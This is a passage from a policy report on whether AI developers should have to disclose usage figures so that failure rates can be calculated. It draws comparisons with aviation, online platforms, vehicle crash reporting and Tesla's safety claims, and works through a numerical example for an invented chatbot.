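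Whether departures or flight hours are the better unit depends on the kind of accident, as with trips and miles for robotaxis. Departures suit accidents during take-off and landing, since every flight takes off and lands once. A rate per flight hour would make an airline with short flights look more dangerous than an equally safe one with long flights.

Engine hours are the better unit for mid-flight engine failures. Under an FAA rule (14 CFR 21.4), manufacturers of twin-engine airliners approved for long flights far from an airport, and the manufacturers of their engines, must file a report, normally every month. It must include every engine shutdown, the average shutdown rate over the past 12 months, and the hours and flights the fleet completed.

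The FAA uses these rates to help decide how far such an aircraft may fly from the nearest suitable airport. Its general limit had long been 60 minutes' flying time with one engine out. As engines became more reliable, it allowed approved airlines 120 minutes from 1985 and 180 minutes from 1988. For a 180-minute approval, the target is now at most 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, or one every 50,000 engine hours.

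A rough calculation shows why that rate is acceptable. A seven-hour flight with two engines adds up to 14 engine hours, so an engine shuts down about once in 3,600 flights. The chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 in 50,000. If the failures are independent, both engines fail on about one flight in 60 million. Contaminated fuel or a maintenance error could affect both engines at once, so the FAA also has rules on fuel systems and maintenance.

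Aviation also has some evidence on what share of incidents get reported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

The data are weaker for private flying because most private pilots do not have to report their hours. The FAA estimates those hours with an annual survey of aircraft owners.

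### Monthly users of online platforms

Since February 2023, Article 24 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms and search engines, except those run by small companies, to publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU over the previous six months. They must do this at least every six months. Companies should count each person once where they can, but they do not have to track people across devices to do so.

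A platform with at least 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, can become a "very large online platform". It then has to assess the risks it poses to society, take steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit every year. In April 2023 the Commission used the first published figures to designate 17 platforms and two search engines.

One of them, the online clothes shop Zalando, went to court over whom the Commission should count. It had reported more than 83 million monthly users, but argued that only those who saw products from outside sellers were using it as a platform, and that there were far fewer than 45 million of them. The EU's General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025. The company could not show which visitors had seen these products, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. The ruling gives companies a reason to keep records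 that separate one kind of use from another.

The same law has produced one of the few compulsory usage figures for a chatbot. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. The figure excludes the rest of ChatGPT and, like other user counts, does not show how much each person used the service. Lawmakers designed the measure to show how many people a platform reaches, so it is better suited to estimating how many people a problem could affect than to calculating a failure rate per conversation.

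The table compares the rules by what companies have to report and what the public can see.

| Rule | Failures reported | Use reported | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents, high-risk systems | Only users affected | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and code | Serious incidents, most capable models | Description of use | No duty to publish incident reports |
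| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | None | Anonymous annual summary |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | None | Annual reports promised |
| California SB 243 | None, only crisis referrals | None | Data posted online |
| EU medicines | Side effects | Sales, prescriptions, patients exposed | Regulators' conclusions |
| EU medical devices | Incidents and side effects | Sales, user population, frequency where practicable | Not normally public |
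| US medical device reports | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | None | Public database |
| US airlines | Accidents | Departures and flight hours | Traffic data and accident rates |
| EU online platforms, Article 24 | None | Monthly users | At least every six months |

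## Whether AI developers should have to report use

Drug companies in the EU must tell regulators roughly how many people take each medicine, but hardly any rule makes an AI developer report how much people use its systems. Some researchers and legislators want such usage disclosure to become compulsory, with the reports going to a regulator, the public or both. The case for it has four premises:

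1. Developers already hold the figures.
2. Outsiders' estimates of use can be wrong by large factors.
3. Companies publish the figures that suit them.
4. Regulators need to know whether a rise in reported harm comes from wider use or from worse systems.

If all four premises are true, a duty to report use would give regulators information they need and cannot reliably get elsewhere, with little burden on companies. Each premise holds better for some AI systems than for others.

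### How well the premises hold up

Developers hold most of the raw numbers on use. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers processes every message, and OpenAI has published counts of users and messages. Carmakers can count miles too. MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation, studied driver assistance with mileage data pooled from several manufacturers. Some readings came through the cars' data connections and others from visits to dealers. The study showed that analysts could use the mileage of individual vehicles to control for exposure. The data came from a partnership between government and industry, which shows that companies sometimes share mileage without a legal duty to do so.

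The figures are harder to produce when they must count a narrow kind of use. A chatbot developer knows how many messages its servers handled, but has to classify them to count conversations about medicine doses. A model's developer may also know less about its use than the company that built a product on it. For example, a vendor of hiring software can count the applications it screens, but the model's developer may see only text requests. Santoro notes that these vendors do not report their volume and that no regulator tracks automated hiring decisions at scale.

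The second premise has good support. In the self-harm estimate by Mengesha and colleagues, changing the assumed number of conversations per user raises the 2025 total from 12 million to 106 million.

Tesla's safety claims show how selective voluntary figures can be. The company's executives have said that cars using "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), its driver assistance system, are up to ten times safer than human drivers. In June 2026 the Office of Sen. Markey (2026) released a letter in which Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal listed problems with the comparison, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation:

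- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with American crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. If airbags deploy in a third of towing crashes, a car that is exactly as safe as the average will look three times safer.
- It compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if FSD was active within the last five seconds. Under the federal reporting order, the limit is 30 seconds, so a driver who takes over ten seconds before a crash appears in one count and not the other.
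- It relied on data that the cars send automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it.

None of these problems concerns mileage, so a duty to report miles would not have stopped Tesla from making the comparison, but it would have let the road safety regulator, NHTSA, check the claim by dividing the number of crashes already reported to it by the miles Tesla reported. That crash rate would still be a minimum, because carmakers do not hear about every crash in a privately owned car.

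Companies also choose whether to publish anything. Those with good records have more reason to, so published failure rates are probably lower than the rate for the industry as a whole. Customers could treat silence as a bad sign, but a company may also keep quiet to hide a small market share. Santoro expects insurers to add pressure, since several have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that will not reveal how much people use its products, but it would have little reason to share that information.

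Regulators need to separate wider use from worse systems for some purposes but not others. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus, its software needs fixing however many miles the fleet has covered. But a regulator needs a failure rate to decide which of two companies to investigate first, check whether a fix worked, or test a claim that a system is ten times safer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that for such comparisons, exposure (how much a system is used) is part of what the evaluation measures and cannot be left as a later correction.

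### The dispute over vehicle mileage

American legislators and researchers have been asking NHTSA for compulsory mileage reports for years. In April 2024 members of the House of Representatives wrote to the agency, urging it to make companies report their driverless miles in each jurisdiction in a standard way (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2024). When NHTSA invited comments on its crash reporting order in spring 2026, IIHS asked for standardised mileage reports, which would have let its researchers calculate a crash rate for Cruise as well as Waymo. VDOT, Virginia's transport department, also recommended collecting mileage and wanted states to have direct access to the data.

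NHTSA turned down these requests in May. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding safety defects from individual crash reports, and said it was not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency said that requiring total mileage "would alter the focus and burdens of the reporting requirements", and that it could still ask a company for its mileage during an investigation.

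By then, though, NHTSA has already chosen whom to investigate. Suppose two fleets each report 20 similar crashes in a year, one after 2 million miles and the other after 20 million. The first fleet crashes ten times as often per mile, but nothing in the reports gives the agency a reason to investigate it first.

NHTSA also has some interest in trends, which are hard to interpret without mileage. It kept the 30-second limit partly because changing it might make new reports harder to compare with earlier ones. When the agency forecast how many driver assistance reports it would receive, it accounted for the number of vehicles with such systems.

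The burden of a simple mileage report would probably be small. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours to prepare and that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319 under the previous version. It expects the order to cover an average of 110 companies. If each spent two hours a month on a mileage report, they would add 2,640 hours a year, or 14%. The total would return to its old level only if each report took about nine hours. A detailed breakdown would take more work, especially at first, when companies would have to build the software to produce it.

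Markey and Blumenthal wrote their letter three weeks after NHTSA's notice. They argued that the agency's description of its order "confirms the problem", because companies use safety statistics to promote their technology while the regulator lacks the data to check them. They asked NHTSA to require companies to report the number of miles driven and vehicles deployed, crash severity, road type, operating conditions, and the data and method behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports of events other than crashes, such as blocking an ambulance. According to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not respond to requests for comment.

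Two bills in Congress would require companies to report miles driven. The U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026), which Markey introduced in January, would require monthly reports that break down the miles by model, software version, state, county, whether the road was a freeway, and whether anyone was in the vehicle. NHTSA would publish the data in machine-readable form and could not reduce the requirements for ten years. The SELF-DRIVE Act would require much less. According to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers would report their total miles with an automated driving system engaged every quarter for at least five years. This would probably exclude FSD, which is a driver assistance system.

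Of the two, only the Senate bill would let analysts calculate a separate crash rate for each software version.

NHTSA prefers to test how automated vehicles behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and measure them with objective tests, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Unlike a crash rate, a test could keep a car that cannot handle a construction zone off the road before it hurts anyone.

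Tests cannot show how often rare failures happen on real roads. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one. Mileage and tests therefore complement each other, and NHTSA may end up with both. The plan for tests, as listed by the Office of Management and Budget, also includes metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". NHTSA also intends to make its crash reporting order a permanent regulation, and Sidley has noted that the new rule might widen what companies must report.

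### Proposals for chatbots and other AI systems

For AI that does not drive, the proposals come mainly from researchers. Stein and colleagues list data that governments could start requesting from companies, including these measures of use:

| Data | Usual source | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume | Company hosting the model | Coarse |
| Volume by industry | Company hosting the model | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
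| Volume by region | Company hosting the model | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Developer of the application | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Anonymised chats from users who agree | Developer of the application | Privacy, and unrepresentative users |

Stein and colleagues want to do more than calculate failure rates. For example, they want governments to notice when a whole industry comes to depend on a few models. For failure rates, the most useful item is probably the purpose of requests, because it identifies the conversations in which a particular harm could occur. Stein and colleagues also suggest collecting the number of requests that companies refuse and accounts that they close. This would help to count attempted misuse, but they warn that companies might respond by looking less hard for it.

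Stein and colleagues would let governments start with voluntary requests, which are quicker and more flexible, but the most cooperative companies would supply most of the information. Legislation would reach the less cooperative ones. They cite as a model the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. A statistics office may suit this task better than a safety regulator because it already collects figures from individual companies and publishes totals. But it would have to give the regulator the figures for each product before anyone could compare products.

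AI developers run their most capable models inside their own companies to write code, carry out research and produce training data. Outsiders can barely estimate this use because it generates no web traffic, app downloads or survey answers. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to disclose which tasks the models do, whether they typically work for seconds or for days without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also want developers to report what proportion of the computing power for running models internally goes to such sensitive work.

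These answers would help outsiders judge how dangerous a failure might be, but most would not provide the amount of use needed to calculate a failure rate. For example, if sensitive work's share of computing rises from 30% to 40% while total computing doubles, the computing used for sensitive work grows by a factor of 2.7, but someone who saw only the percentages might infer that it grew by a third. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the total number of internal deployments but gave it a lower priority. The number of hours that models worked without supervision would be more useful to an analyst, because one deployment may last an hour and another a month.

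Under the proposal, developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. California already requires regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and New York will too, so developers could add hours of use to those summaries.

### Trade secrets and privacy

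A breakdown of use by industry or country could show a competitor where to sell. Totals are less sensitive for the market leader, which often advertises them, than for a smaller company that does not want investors to see how far behind it is. Stein and colleagues add that making some figures public might benefit the economy by encouraging competition.

Regulators can limit what competitors learn by publishing ranges instead of exact figures. Suppose a company reports between 100 million and 200 million conversations. The geometric mean, 141 million, is wrong by a factor of at most about 1.4. If the reporting fraction is uncertain by a factor of 3, using the range raises the combined uncertainty only to a factor of about 3.2. Ranges are much worse for measuring trends, because a service could grow from 110 million conversations to 190 million without leaving its range. Publishing exact figures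 after a delay of some months would preserve the trend and give competitors only old data.

Developers could instead give exact figures only to the regulator. This protects companies best, but outside researchers could not check the regulator's calculations. Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. Charnock and colleagues give a separate reason for keeping internal use secret. They fear that if one developer publicly revealed a large shift of computing power towards its own AI research, its rivals might feel they had to speed up theirs.

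Users' privacy is easier to protect than trade secrets, as long as companies report only counts, not conversations. The number of messages sent in France last month identifies nobody, but small counts are riskier. If a company reported one conversation about suicide in a village in one week, neighbours might guess whose it was, so companies should combine small groups until no figure describes only a few people. The Senate bill on vehicle data similarly bars personal information about drivers who use assistance systems.

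Counting conversations about a sensitive subject requires a person or a program to read them. Developers already scan chats automatically for misuse, but a rule that made them classify every conversation by subject would go further. A random sample would usually be enough, and developers would not have to read or classify the rest for this purpose. If 1,000 conversations in a sample of 100,000 concern medicine doses, the share is about 1%, with a sampling error of roughly 6% of that figure.

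### Small companies and flattering units

A reporting system costs about as much to set up for a company with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of their proposal to come at the start, when developers have to list their deployments and decide how to report on them. The obvious solution is to exempt small companies, as the EU does when it requires online platforms to publish user numbers.

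An exemption for small companies creates two problems. First, a small service can be unusually risky, for example if it offers therapy to teenagers. Regulators could require exempt companies to keep basic counts and hand them over after a serious incident, which would take little work in a normal year. Second, the analyst must leave exempt companies' failures out of the failure count. Suppose large companies have 90% of the use and 70% of the reported failures. Dividing all failures by the large companies' use would make their failure rate look 43% higher than it is.

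Companies that must report use could still choose a flattering unit, as the makers of chatbots A and B could. Reporting both messages and users mostly solves this, because anyone can then calculate both rates. Developers have more freedom in how they define a unit. If a developer decides that a conversation ends after ten minutes of silence instead of a day, it may report three times as many conversations and cut its apparent failure rate by two thirds.

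Regulators would therefore need to define the units themselves, and to require any company that changes its method to report one period under both the old and the new definition. They would also need some way to check the figures. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify reports on internal use, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This seems optimistic when only the company holds the evidence that could contradict the record. A better reply is that companies can give outsiders access. For a recent review, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models. Auditors with similar access to a company's logs could recount one month of use and compare it with the report.

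### Models that anyone can run

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot count what people do with it on their own computers, so no law could make the developer report that use. A law could require cloud companies that host such models to report use, but use on private machines would still go uncounted.

Suppose hosts report 60 million conversations with an open model, and private machines handle between 20 million and 120 million more. The total is then between 80 million and 180 million, so the highest estimate is 2.25 times the lowest. An analyst could calculate an incident rate for hosted use alone, but would need to know which incidents involved a hosted copy, and news reports seldom include that.

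This limits what a reporting duty can achieve, but it is a poor reason to exempt ChatGPT or Gemini, whose developers can count their use. A more serious worry is that the duty could be unfair to closed models. If only closed models have usable failure rates, journalists and regulators may concentrate on those models' failures, and an open model could look safer just because nobody can calculate its rate.

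### Harm that nobody reports

Usage figures don't show how many failures never reach a database, which is why an exact count of uses barely narrowed the range for the translation service's failure rate. Opponents of a reporting duty could reasonably ask why companies should pay to produce a precise count of uses when the count of failures is so incomplete.

Precise figures on use could make comparisons between AI systems more misleading. Suppose two chatbots each have 10 million conversations and 1,000 failures. One company makes it easy to complain and publishes 100 failures, while the other publishes 20. Their reported rates are 10 and 2 per million, so the more open company's chatbot looks five times as dangerous. Raw counts would give the same false impression, but people would be more likely to trust an official rate. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern that developers who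 must publish their findings may examine their own practices less closely.

Auditors could solve part of this problem by looking for failures in a random sample of conversations. A sample of 100,000 should contain about ten cases of a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, whether or not anyone complained. Dividing the number of known reports by the estimated total number of failures would give the fraction that gets reported. The method does not work for very rare failures, or for harms that don't appear in the conversation, such as something a user did the next day.

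The objection is therefore right that usage disclosure cannot replace better incident reporting. It is strongest where use is already fairly well known, as with the number of people who use ChatGPT. But outsiders' estimates of use may be wrong by a factor of five or ten for a specific kind of conversation or for hiring decisions, and the uncertainty about use can then be greater than the uncertainty about the number of incidents.

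### A minimal disclosure

The objections are reasons to keep the report short and require it only from large companies, with totals for the public and breakdowns for the regulator. The table shows what such a report might contain for an invented chatbot.

| Item | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Chatbot C, version 4.1 | Lets an analyst match failures to the right software |
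| Period | July to September | Failures and use must cover the same dates |
| Unit | A conversation, which ends after 30 minutes without a message | Prevents silent changes of definition |
| Total volume | 400 million conversations, 20 million users | Allows rates per conversation and per user |
| Volume for a specific risk | 4 million conversations about medicine doses | Excludes uses in which the harm could not occur |
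| Country | US 120 million, EU 90 million, elsewhere 190 million | Lets national regulators calculate their own rates |
| Setting | Personal 300 million, business 80 million, schools 20 million | Stops growth in one setting from hiding a problem in another |
| Counting method | Server logs for the total, a random sample of 100,000 for doses | Lets others judge and repeat the count |
| Error range | Total within 1%, doses within 10% | Feeds directly into the uncertainty of the rate |
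| Access | Totals public after 90 days, the rest for the regulator and approved researchers | Protects trade secrets and small groups of users |

Most of these items have a precedent in the Senate's vehicle bill, which would require reports to include the software version, the place and the type of road. It would not require the counting method or an error range, perhaps because a mile is easier to define than a conversation.

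Suppose incident databases hold 60 reports from those three months in which Chatbot C recommended too high a dose. The analyst thinks about 2% of such failures are reported, with an uncertainty factor of 3, which implies about 3,000 failures. Before the company discloses anything, the analyst uses web traffic and surveys to estimate 3 million conversations about doses, with an uncertainty factor of 5. The estimated failure rate is therefore 1,000 per million conversations. The company then discloses its own count of 4 million, which lowers the estimate to 750 per million.

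| What the analyst has | Failures per million dose conversations, 95% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate of use | 140 to 7,100 | 51 |
| Company's count of use | 240 to 2,300 | 10 |
| Outside estimate of use, but reporting fraction known within a factor of 1.5 | 190 to 5,400 | 29 |
| Company's count, and reporting fraction known within a factor of 1.5 | 460 to 1,200 | 2.7 |

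All four intervals include chance variation in the 60 reports. The disclosure makes the range about five times narrower, a bigger improvement than knowing the reporting fraction much more precisely would bring by itself. The top of the range is still ten times the bottom, and nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing how many failures went unreported.

Disclosure could also change the analyst's view of the trend. If the next three months bring 90 reports, the chatbot appears to be getting worse. If the company then discloses that conversations about doses doubled to 8 million, the analyst can calculate that reported failures per conversation fell by a quarter, with a 95% interval from a 47% fall to a 7% rise. That would be encouraging if people reported the same fraction of failures as before. But if that fraction fell from 2% to 1.5%, the true rate was 750 failures per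 million conversations in both periods.
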